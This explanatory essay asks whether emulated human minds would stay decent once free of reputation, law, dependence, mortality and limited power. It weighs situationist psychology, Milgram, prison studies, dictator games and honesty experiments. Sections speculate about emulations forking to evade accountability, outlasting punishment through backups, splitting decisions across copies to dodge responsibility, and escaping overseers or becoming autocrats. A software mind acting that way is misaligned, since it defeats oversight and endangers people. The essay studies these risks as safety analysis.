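# Would emulated human minds behave well without the social constraints that humans live under?

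## Why might emulated humans be thought safe, and what does that assume?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind as software. Engineers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to capture how its cells connect and behave, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model. The resulting program, called an emulation, would reproduce the brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. People also call the process mind uploading, and the economist Robin Hanson shortened "emulation" to "em".

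The technical literature on emulating human minds goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Some people in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing great harm, hope that emulations would be safer than AI built from scratch, because they would start out as people, and people mostly treat one another decently. How far that hope is justified depends on why people behave decently. A scan would copy a person's character but not the police, the neighbours or the certainty of death, which may also restrain them.

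Nobody has emulated a human brain, so every claim about how emulations would behave is an inference, even when it draws on good evidence about humans.

### How an emulation would work

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both match a brain's outputs, but only an emulation has to do so by reproducing the brain's internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. For example, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) trained on one person's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent something, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. This difference matters for safety because an imitation can sound kind without containing whatever made the original person kind.

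Emulating a brain involves three steps. First, researchers record the living brain to learn which cells fire, when, and in response to what. Next, they map its structure, which destroys the brain with current methods. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick, and image each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons and the synapses between them through the images, and people correct its mistakes. Finally, modellers give each neuron a set of equations. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold; more detailed models track the currents through the cell's membrane. The modellers adjust the parameters until the model reproduces the recorded activity, test it on recordings they held back, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body.

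An emulation also needs rules for learning, because experience changes synapses. These rules are probably the hardest part to get right, and they affect whether an emulation can be trusted. Drugs can change a person's mood, memory and personality without changing the brain's wiring, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might begin as the right person and drift into somebody else. Machine learning could fill the gaps in what scientists know about neurons, but *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that this weakens the argument for safety, because the result could resemble a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as its inhuman learning methods take effect.

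Emulating a human brain is still a long way off. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, but Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 neurons that reviewers have fully checked. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a shorter summary from the same project, names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms, and suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The most advanced work is on fruit flies. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons walking and grooming in a simulated body, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the model cannot form a memory.

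Max Schons, who led the 2025 project, guessed in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human brain could be emulated by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, if someone first succeeds with a much smaller brain. He allowed that it could take another 20 to 50 years. Participants in a 2024 workshop of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technology, were far more optimistic. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports their rough estimate of about ten years and $2–4 billion, though not all of them agreed on it. AI may shorten the schedule, but the tissue must still be fixed, sliced and imaged. A Stanford initiative to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, which The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covered in November, is at an even earlier stage. Scientists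 plan to spend five years collecting the data for it.

Running an emulation would also be expensive. By a rough estimate, each one would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (Nvidia's data-centre chips) or their equivalent, mainly to hold the state of every synapse in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The first emulations would therefore be few, and whoever owned the machines could switch them off. Worries about emulations escaping human restraints mostly apply to a later stage, when hardware is cheaper or the emulations control some of it.

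### What software minds could do that people cannot

Most of the differences between an emulation and a person exist because an emulation is data. Someone with access to the data, possibly the emulation itself, can start a copy, which is a second running instance. The two are identical at first but diverge as they have different experiences. Splitting a running emulation this way is called forking. All the copies descended from one scanned person make up a lineage, which Hanson calls a clan. A backup is a stored, inactive state of an emulation that someone can use to restart it after an accident or a deletion.

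Software can also run faster than a brain. An emulation's speed-up is the number of hours it experiences in one hour of clock time, so that

subjective time = clock time × speed-up.

An emulation running at five times human speed, which may be near the limit for today's hardware, would experience ten days in a weekend. Someone could also edit it, at least in principle, because every connection in the model is a number that can be changed. Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, adds that similar copies might merge again, and that uploads could communicate at much higher bandwidth than speech.

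### The case for trusting them

In May 2023 the Foresight Institute brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to discuss whether faster progress on emulation could reduce the danger from AI. The institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a possible source of software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". An aligned system has aims that fit those of the people it affects. The workshop's concern was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly anything a human mind can, may arrive before anyone knows how to align it. Friendly software minds could help people cope with that. The organisers attached conditions to this idea: AGI must not come too soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation considerably, and the hurry must not create new risks.

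The 2024 workshop went further. Rao reports a working group's view that emulation could produce entities with superhuman capabilities that are "aligned by default". A table of benefits and risks lists high-fidelity emulation as solving alignment outright, "as humans of high enough fidelity are aligned with humans". The example given is a "singleton" emulation able to compete with AGI. A singleton is an agent so powerful that it has no rival, and a human mind in that position would be about as far as possible from the conditions in which people have shown themselves to be decent.

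These statements assume that a scan preserves a person's character. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) says explicitly that the emulation begins as an exact replica, with the original's memories, personality traits and internal value system, which is why it matters so much whom to upload first. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the researcher Daniel Eth thought in 2017 that emulation was likely to be the best path to safe AGI, especially if the brains came from particularly moral people.

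Bostrom gave a more careful case in 2014, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reduces it to three reasons, each with a reply.

- **Mutual understanding.** People have long experience of people, so they should be able to predict what emulations will do, and emulations should understand them in turn. But that experience is of minds that think at human speed, and it may be a poor guide to much faster ones.
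- **Inherited values.** Emulations should have human motives and values because they come from humans. Human motives, however, include aggression and the pursuit of power.
- **A slower transition.** Emulation needs enormous investment in scanning and recording, so the world should see it coming and have time to prepare. Cruder simulations might nevertheless speed up the work on better ones, and the last stretch could go quickly.

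*NeuroAI for AI Safety* has an answer to all three replies, which is that emulations need only be safer than the other routes to AGI. That is fair, and they may well be safer, but this wouldn't show that they are safe. People would still need to know how an emulation would behave to decide how much power to give it and which safeguards to keep.

### The step in dispute

The stronger conclusion depends on a "humans are safe" premise, which is that people can trust an emulation with great capability because the person it came from behaves acceptably. The argument has the following steps.

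1. This person behaves acceptably in ordinary human life.
2. The person's conduct comes from the brain, which holds their values, habits and ways of reasoning.
3. A good enough emulation reproduces that brain, so it starts with the same values, habits and ways of reasoning.
4. **So the emulation will behave acceptably in its own circumstances, with copies, backups, high speed and great capability. (This is the disputed step.)**
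5. So people can safely give it great capability.

Step 3 may fail for technical reasons, as with the faulty learning rules. Even if the copying were perfect, step 4 would still be a problem, because it uses a person's good behavior in one setting to predict that their emulation will behave well in another.

A person's conduct depends on their disposition, meaning everything the brain itself contributes, and on their situation. A perfect emulation has the same disposition and responds to situations in the same way. But others know how the person behaves only in the situations in which they have seen them. Step 4 is a claim about how the person would behave living as a software mind, and nobody has ever seen anyone in that situation. Better scanning makes it more certain that the emulation will do what the person would have done there, but it cannot show whether that conduct would be good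 or bad.

Bostrom himself saw the problem, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists their reasons for thinking emulations less safe, including that an emulated brain may be less moral than the physical one because its environment and abilities will be so different. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, has a related worry about how human values hold up in unfamiliar situations. At the 2024 workshop, Maria Avramidou of Oxford, a proponent of emulation, argued that a successful emulation should have the same values as a biological human, so its makers would not have to specify them. But she added that later drift in those values depends on the environment, and that people should think about what incentives emulations would have to copy themselves or to cooperate with humans.

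How serious the problem is depends on how much ordinary good conduct comes from *D* and how much from *S*. A shop assistant who has never stolen from the till may be following an internalised norm, a rule she would keep even if breaking it brought no outside penalty. Or she may be honest because the manager counts the money every night, which is an external constraint, something outside a person that punishes or prevents bad conduct. Her record would look the same either way, and she may not know which it is. A scan would copy the norm. It would also copy her expectation of the nightly count, so an emulation of her might stay honest out of habit until it learned that nobody was counting.

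Dearnaley objects that humans are not aligned with one another, and that if they were, they would never have bothered with law enforcement or locks. Having human desires is different from caring about other people's desires, which in its full form is rare enough to have a special name, love. Most people do have a conscience and some sense of fairness. Dearnaley thinks this is enough for humans of ordinary ability who live under a legal system, but far from enough for an upload with superhuman powers. He gives Stalin as an example of how badly things can go, though he expects that even a very moral person would be in danger of becoming a meddling autocrat.

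The existence of locks is weak evidence about most people's honesty, because a town needs them even if only one resident in fifty would steal. If most people would be honest anyway, choosing carefully whom to scan might do much to make emulations safe. Dearnaley's argument about power is harder to answer because it applies to the honest majority as well. But his evidence is the record of autocrats, and he concedes that people who become autocrats may not be typical.

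He concludes that uploads would need a legal system run by an aligned AI more intelligent than any of them, so AI would have to be aligned before anyone is uploaded, the reverse of the order hoped for at the Foresight workshops. One reader replied to his essay that researchers could edit, monitor and control an uploaded human, and might get something safer than an unfamiliar neural network. The reader also called the idea dystopian. It no longer rests on the premise that humans are safe, because the safety would come from the researchers' control rather than the person's decency.

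### Five constraints that emulations might escape

At least five external constraints keep people in check, and some property of emulations threatens each of them.

| Constraint | How it restrains people | What might weaken it for emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Others remember what someone did and treat them accordingly | Forking: one copy does the deed, and the others disown it or take a new identity |
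| Law | Police and courts find offenders and punish or confine them | Copies and backups outlast the punishment of one instance; a fast mind can finish before anyone investigates |
| Mutual dependence | People need one another for food, work, care and company | Copies can supply one another's labour and company |
| Mortality | Death ends every career and every tyranny | Backups, and a mind that need not age |
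| Limited power | One person has one body and 24 hours a day, and needs willing helpers | Copying, speed-up and editing multiply what one person can do |

The right-hand column is inference, and the same technology can also make emulations more constrained than people. Early emulations would depend on the owners of the tens of thousands of chips they run on more completely than any employee depends on an employer. An operator can pause an emulation, inspect it or restore it to an earlier state, which no government can do to a citizen. Whether emulations end up more or less constrained than people depends largely on who controls the hardware and the data.

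Weaker constraints also don't always lead to worse conduct. Many people return lost wallets, for example, even when they could keep them without being caught. The closest evidence comes from people who lost one constraint while the others stayed mostly in place, such as people acting anonymously, residents of cities where the police have stopped working, and officials who answer to no one. These people still expected to die and could not copy themselves, limits that emulated humans might not have.

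## Does good conduct come from character or from the situation?

Situationism is the view that people's circumstances predict what they will do better than their character traits do. Psychologists developed it in the late 1960s, and few would defend its original claims now. Around 2000, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used the old experiments to argue that most people lack virtues such as honesty and compassion, at least as philosophers had understood them. If they are right, there is less reason to accept the disputed step in the case for emulations, which is the inference from good conduct in ordinary life to good conduct as software.

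### The case against character

Harman and Doris criticize the idea of what they call global character traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains that such a trait must be stable, meaning that a person shows it repeatedly in situations of the same kind, and consistent, meaning that they show it across very different kinds of situations. A temperate person, for example, eats moderately in restaurants week after week, and is also moderate at home, in airports and with drink. Doris accepts that people have stable "local" traits, such as honesty in the office, which may not carry over to other settings.

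They argue that if most people had global virtues, experiments that vary the setting would find most people behaving virtuously in all of the settings. Instead, trivial details change behaviour a great deal, so they conclude that most people don't have global virtues. Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), allows that a few people may be thoroughly virtuous or vicious. Harman went further, writing in the abstract of a 1999 paper that "there is no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense". He blamed the ordinary belief in character on the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what people do by what they are like and overlooking their circumstances. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, replied that there are good reasons to doubt that an error found in laboratories also pervades everyday judgement.

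### Hurry, coins and bystanders

The argument is persuasive largely because the situational details are so small. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to the building next door and record a short talk. Some were to speak on careers for seminary students, others on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded stranger after two religious men have passed him by. An assistant told some students that they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

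According to Stanford SPARQ, 63% of the unhurried students stopped, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Neither the topic of the talk nor the students' type of religiosity made a significant difference, but the analysis covered only 40 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of either. The hurried students also had somebody waiting for them, so some critics of situationism would describe them as torn between two obligations rather than lacking compassion.

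One striking finding about how situations affect helping has failed to replicate. In 1972 the psychologists Isen and Levin left a dime in the coin-return slot of a phone booth for some callers and not for others, then had someone drop papers nearby. Of the callers who found a dime, 88% helped pick up the papers, compared with 4% of the rest. Blevins and Murphy repeated the experiment in 1974, as did Weyant and Clark in 1977, and neither pair found the effect. Other studies do link good mood to helping, so mood probably matters somewhat, but there is no good reason to believe that finding a dime makes such a large difference.

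Experiments on bystanders have a better record. In 1969 Latané and Rodin let people overhear a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those in a room with a stranger who did nothing. Psychologists call this drop in helping the bystander effect. However, *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a 2025 paper, cites a meta-analysis which found that the effect disappears in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can make people more likely to step in.

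Recordings of real violence fit this. Philpot and colleagues examined 219 CCTV videos of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the incidents, and the risk to those who intervene is low, according to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a 2025 review. On average, 3.76 of the 16.29 bystanders in each video intervened, or roughly a quarter. A victim could usually count on help from someone, but not from any particular person. How a particular person would act matters more for emulations, because a lineage starts from one person, who may not be among those who would help. These incidents also took place on public streets in front of witnesses, so they are evidence of how people act when others can see them.

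### Milgram's obedience experiments

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962 are the most famous evidence that situations strongly affect conduct. An experimenter told a volunteer, the "teacher", to test the memory of a "learner" in another room and give him an electric shock for each wrong answer, using thirty switches that went up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. As the voltage rose, he shouted protests, demanded to be let out and screamed, while the experimenter stayed in the teacher's room and urged the teacher to go on.

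In the baseline version, 62.5% of the teachers went to 450 volts, about 500 times the rate predicted by psychiatrists who had read the plan. But results varied widely across the 23 versions Milgram ran. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants in those versions, 43.6% obeyed. The table shows some of the paper's counts.

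| What Milgram changed | Teachers who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Nothing: the learner is next door and his protests are audible (baseline) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The teacher has to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
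| The experimenter leaves, with a phone number to call | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The situation plainly mattered in Milgram's obedience experiments. Obedience rose with pressure from the experimenter and distance from the victim. People who were free to choose the voltage almost never chose the highest one. The harm came mainly from institutional pressure on people who would not have done it unprompted.

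It is less clear why Milgram's participants obeyed. Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's will. A rival explanation is that they dreaded a face-to-face confrontation. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports an analysis that sorted versions of Milgram's experiment by whether stopping required an open clash with the experimenter. An average of 54.61% of participants went to the end when it did, compared with 11.25% when it did not.

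Milgram's headline obedience figure probably overstates how willing people were to hurt anyone. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) describes an analysis of his unpublished records, which found that many obedient participants had seen through the cover story, while those who believed it tended to be more defiant. Comparisons between versions of the experiment are more reliable than this figure, but not fully reliable, because some versions were harder to take seriously.

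Recordings of Milgram's sessions have raised more doubts. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports on David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's study of 136 recorded sessions. For every shock, the teacher had to complete five steps, including reading out the question and announcing the voltage. None of the fully obedient teachers did this correctly throughout. They broke the procedure in 48.4% of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Teachers who eventually refused to continue had broken it in 30.6% of theirs. This casts some doubt on the idea that the obedient teachers went on out of devotion to science, since they were worse at following the rules of the memory test. But stress might explain the difference, and the tapes don't reveal what anyone was thinking.

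Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, so in 2009 Jerry Burger ran a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. About four in five of Milgram's participants who passed that point had gone on to the end, so stopping there still gave a fair idea of who would have done so. Burger found that 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version, a difference that could be due to chance.

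Grzyb and Dolinski used the same shortened procedure with 80 people in Poland to test whether teachers would feel more responsible for a learner they had really taught. Of the teachers who only tested him, 90% pressed all ten switches, compared with 77.5% of those who had taught him first. This difference could again be chance, although the experimenter had to prod the second group significantly more often. The learner in this study never demanded to be released, so the rates are not directly comparable with Burger's. They do suggest that many people will still do as an experimenter asks, at least up to the milder voltages.

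### The two prison studies

In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University. By the second day, according to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, guards were psychologically torturing prisoners, and Zimbardo ended the experiment on day six of a planned two weeks. He concluded that the guards' aggression followed naturally from putting on the uniform. Generations of students learned from the experiment that a role is enough to make ordinary people cruel.

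The archives undermine that lesson. In a 2019 critique based on the experiment's recordings and papers and on interviews with participants, the researcher Thibault Le Texier showed that the experimenters had told the guards what kind of results they wanted and supplied many of the rules. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) describes coaching detailed enough to cover the use of blindfolds and strip searches. On one tape, discussed in In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'*, the "warden" repeatedly presses a guard to act tougher, and the guard keeps resisting.

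Nobody coached the guards in the BBC prison study, which Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran for television in the early 2000s. The guards never became a united or brutal group, and they and the prisoners eventually set up a more equal commune. It did not last, and the organisers stopped the study early after some of the men began planning a harsher regime. The participants also knew that millions of viewers would watch them, so they had reputations to protect. Still, the comparison with the Stanford prison experiment suggests that a guard's role does not make people cruel by itself, since someone in charge at Stanford had asked for cruelty, as in Milgram's laboratory.

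Lönnqvist thinks the whole canon of social psychology leans towards a gloomy view of people, because shocking results win attention and then justify experts in correcting people. In three introductory textbooks he counted about four times as many pages on topics such as conformity, prejudice and aggression as on helping and cooperation. The count is crude because it relies on chapter headings, and textbook space has no bearing on whether a result is true. But the count is a reason not to treat the famous experiments as a fair sample of how people behave.

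### How well traits predict behaviour

Psychologists who study personality had an answer to situationism long before the philosophers took it up. One act is a poor measure of a trait, just as one exam question is a poor measure of ability. In 1979 Seymour Epstein showed that behaviour which looks erratic from one day to the next becomes highly predictable when averaged over many days. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a person's behaviour on any two occasions correlates at *r* (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation between averages over two sets of *k* occasions is then

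*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*).

If people's behavior on one occasion correlates with their behavior on another at only 0.2, their average behavior over 25 occasions correlates with their average over another 25 at 0.86. An honest person may cheat on a given day, but will very probably cheat less over a year than a dishonest person.

In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer challenged the situationists, who had dismissed traits because they rarely correlated with behaviour above 0.3 or 0.4. Funder and Ozer converted several famous situational effects, including Milgram's and the effect of hurry on the seminarians, to correlations and got about 0.36 to 0.42. Haslam and colleagues later reported a similar figure, 0.37, for how much closeness to the learner reduced obedience. By this measure, situations predicted behaviour no better than traits did. Even in Milgram's baseline version, 15 of the 40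 teachers refused to finish, though all 40 faced the same conditions.

These replies support using character to predict behavior in ordinary life, but they offer much less support for doing so with emulations. Averaging works when the new occasions resemble the old ones. Somebody's record over a thousand days at work is good evidence about the next thousand days at work, but the formula doesn't cover a change to a different kind of existence. Averages are also less reassuring when a single act could do enormous harm, because any one act in the example above still correlates with any other at only 0.2.

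Virtue ethicists, who put good character at the centre of morality, have replied in different ways. Rachana Kamtekar argues that the experiments test a cruder idea of character than Aristotle's. For her, a virtue is a disposition to respond appropriately to one's situation, guided by judgement about what makes a life good, so a person may look inconsistent to an observer while acting consistently by their own values and goals. Gopal Sreenivasan argues that a fair test of a trait must use situations that both the psychologist and the person being tested see as calling for it. A student who pockets a stray coin, for example, may not think of that as stealing. Both points make it harder to show that people lack virtue, but neither helps an observer tell who has it, which someone choosing a person to scan would need to know.

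Others concede that virtue is rare and add that philosophers have always thought so. Aristotle wrote that most people avoid wrongdoing "because of the penalties, not because it is disgraceful". This is an early form of the worry that emulations would behave badly without social constraints, but it is one philosopher's opinion and is not based on an experiment.

Christian Miller's view seems to fit the evidence best. He holds that most people have mixed traits, which are global and lasting but combine good dispositions with bad ones, and so are neither virtues nor vices. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver, for example, think the silent bystanders in Latané and Rodin's experiment were confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves. Such a person may both care about the woman in the next room and dread looking foolish, and which motive they act on can depend on whether a stranger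 beside them looks calm.

### What follows for an emulation

Walter Mischel, who had led the situationist movement in psychology, later worked out a model with Yuichi Shoda that describes personality as a stable set of if–then patterns. At a summer camp, one child might reliably lash out when teased but not when an adult gives a warning, and another might do the reverse. Neither child is simply "aggressive", but anyone who has seen them in both situations can predict how they will behave. Mischel and Shoda wrote that "when the if changes, so will the then", even if the personality stays exactly the same.

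A perfect emulation would inherit these patterns, including the ones that nobody has yet seen at work. Guesses about those can be badly wrong, as Milgram's psychiatrists were when they predicted behaviour in an unfamiliar setting, despite knowing a great deal about how people ordinarily behave. So good behaviour in human life is only weak evidence about behaviour as a software mind, and it weakens as the setting grows stranger. It may be decent evidence about an emulation that does familiar office work among familiar colleagues, but it is much weaker evidence about one that directs thousands of its own copies.

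Situationism does not support the further claim that external constraints are what keep people good. Conduct could depend heavily on circumstances even if the police and the neighbours' opinion had little effect on it. In Milgram's laboratory and Zimbardo's prison, the outside pressure pushed people towards harm, and Milgram found that obedience fell by almost two-thirds when the experimenter left the room. An emulation that escaped its overseers might behave better than one that obeyed them, if the overseers were bad.

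The first emulations would be closer to Milgram's teachers than to outlaws. Their owners would have more control over them than any experimenter had over a volunteer. The emulations would probably act on people at a distance, through software, and Milgram's participants were most obedient when someone else delivered the shocks. Seeing two others refuse did the most to help his teachers refuse an order, and emulations might lack that influence. A team of copies from one person starts out with a single disposition, so if the first copy goes along with an order, the rest may well do the same. They might equally all refuse, and the owner would then face a strike by the whole workforce. All of this is inference from experiments on humans.

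Some of the circumstances that affect conduct could be better for an emulation. A sped-up emulation would have more time to think, and might stop for the man in the doorway when a hurried seminarian would not, unless its owner shortened the deadlines to match. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Doris's practical advice is to become more aware of how situations influence us so that we can confront them better. Whoever runs an emulation could go further and design its situation to encourage good or bad conduct.

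These experiments lack temptation. Milgram's teachers gained nothing by choosing a high voltage, so although only one in 40 went to the highest voltage when free to choose, that doesn't show what people do when they would gain from harming someone. An experimenter was also watching them. To learn how much decency depends on the fear of being found out, researchers have to give people something to gain and make sure nobody can trace what they did.

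## How do people behave when nobody can identify or punish them?

In Plato's *Republic*, the character Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and one by an unjust man, and predicts that both men would soon behave the same way. He argues that people would like to wrong others and get away with it, but they are more afraid of being wronged, so they agree on laws against it. He adds that other people would think anyone who had the ring and never misused it was an idiot, though they would praise him in public.

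Plato thought that people should do right even with the ring, as Case (2022) explains in *Why be Moral?*. But Glaucon's claim is about what people would do, and researchers can test it by giving people a chance to gain at someone else's expense without anyone being able to trace the act to them. An emulation that could act through untraceable copies would be in a similar position to someone with the ring.

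### Giving to a stranger

In the dictator game, one person (the dictator) receives some money and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled 616 versions of the experiment and found that dictators gave away 28% of the money on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money evenly and 5% gave it all away.

In most dictator games, the recipient doesn't know who the dictator is, but the experimenter does. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, hid each dictator's choice from the experimenter too. Each dictator took an unmarked envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Most envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. The dictator kept any ten items and left the other ten for a stranger in another room, so that every returned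 envelope felt equally thick. Of the 36 dictators who had money to share, about two-thirds left none of it, 84% left at most $1, and only two split it equally.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that most giving in these games comes from concern about what others expect, and little from a private wish to be fair. A dictator may worry that the experimenter will think them greedy or won't invite them back. However, the design also gave dictators an excuse, because two of the fourteen envelopes in each session contained only blank slips. A recipient who got no money couldn't tell whether the dictator had been selfish or had never had any. The experiment can't separate the effect of this excuse from the effect of hiding the choice from the experimenter.

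How much dictators give also depends heavily on what else they are allowed to do. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5. Some dictators could only give, while others could also take some of the stranger's money.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer to the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
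| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, but both players had worked for their money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

If dictators gave because they cared about the stranger's income, the option to take should not have stopped them from giving. List thinks that people infer what is expected of them from the options they have. Keeping everything is the meanest choice when dictators can only give, but it looks fairly decent once they can also take. Nicholas Bardsley found the same pattern independently. Engel's analysis showed no significant effect of the option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann found a clear one when they reanalysed his data in 2014.

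A recent replication suggests that the option to take mostly affects people who are neither the most selfish nor the most generous. In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (Abraham and Krčál, 2026), the share of dictators who gave something fell from 64% to 42% when they could also take, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. About a third of the students chose the most selfish option available in each version of the game (36% when they could only give and 32% when they could also take).

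List's last version is the most relevant to safety, because people who live alongside powerful emulations can do without gifts but need the emulations to leave their property alone. When both students had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took, and 28% took some of the stranger's earnings.

### Avoiding the facts

Some people who would not knowingly harm a stranger prefer not to find out whether they are doing so. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, offered participants a choice between option A, which paid them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5, and 74% chose B. In another version, a coin toss had already settled whether A would pay the stranger $1 or $5, and participants could click a button to find out for free. About half didn't click. When A paid the stranger $1, only 37% of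 participants chose B.

Clicking a button to see how a choice affects the other person takes a little effort, so Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders that were equally easy to open, and ran the experiment double-blind. Fair choices fell from 78% to 22%, but the experiment had only 27 dictators across all its versions. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined data from 6,531 participants across the literature and found a smaller effect. In their data, 40% of participants avoided the information, which reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

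People might avoid learning the facts to protect their image or to spare themselves guilt. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) list both motives in *What's moral wiggle room?*, along with a change in what people believe the social norm is. They also expect some people to be much more susceptible than others, depending on how much they care about other people and about their own image.

Emulations could easily arrange this kind of ignorance. One copy could make a decision while another dealt with the people it affected, without the two ever sharing what they knew. Dana and colleagues also tested a version in which two dictators chose together and the stranger lost out only if both were selfish. Each could leave the fair choice to the other, and fair choices fell in this version too. A decision spread over a thousand copies might give each the same excuse, although this is an inference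 from experiments with pairs of students.

### Are these experiments too kind to people?

Participants in a laboratory know that somebody is studying them. To see what people do when they don't know this, Winking and Mizer had an assistant pretend to be in a hurry to leave Las Vegas and hand casino chips to people waiting at bus stops. Another assistant stood nearby, posing as a stranger they could share the chips with. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, a commentary, reports that none of the 60 people who were unaware of the experiment shared any chips, but adds that this was one study in one population. Winking and Mizer's abstract, reprinted by Decision Science News, concludes that laboratory experiments might greatly exaggerate how generous people are.

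That seems right about generosity towards strangers, but the result is little evidence about whether people would harm them. No ordinary norm requires people to share a windfall with a stranger at a bus stop, and nobody in the Las Vegas study had the chance to steal from the stranger. People behave better in studies of honesty, where there is a well-known rule to break.

### Lying about a die roll

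In the standard test of honesty, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the researcher pays according to the report. Nobody can tell whether a given person lied, but researchers can estimate how many people did, because they know how often a fair die shows each face.

The original Swiss experiment paid participants one franc per point for a reported die roll of one to five, and nothing for a six. About 6.4% reported a six, compared with the 16.7% expected from a fair die. Presumably nobody lies to lose money, so those who reported a six were honest people who had rolled one. Only one in six honest people would roll a six, so the total share of honest people was roughly six times 6.4%, or 39%. A similar calculation from the number of fives suggests that about 20% lied as much as they could. Many of the others seem to have lied a little, such as by claiming a four,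 which pays well but looks less suspicious than a five.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 429 versions of the die and coin experiments, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid $1 per spot, for example, honest reports would average $3.50, the most profitable lie would pay $6, and people's reports would average about $4.10. Higher stakes made little difference, even in studies where participants could earn up to $50.

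Abeler and colleagues think two motives best explain the pattern. People want to be honest, and they want to seem honest, even to a researcher who can't prove they lied. The wish to be honest is an internalised norm, which a scan would copy. The wish to seem honest depends on having an audience, so some of the honesty in these experiments might disappear if an emulation stopped caring what humans thought of it, or if nobody ever saw its reports.

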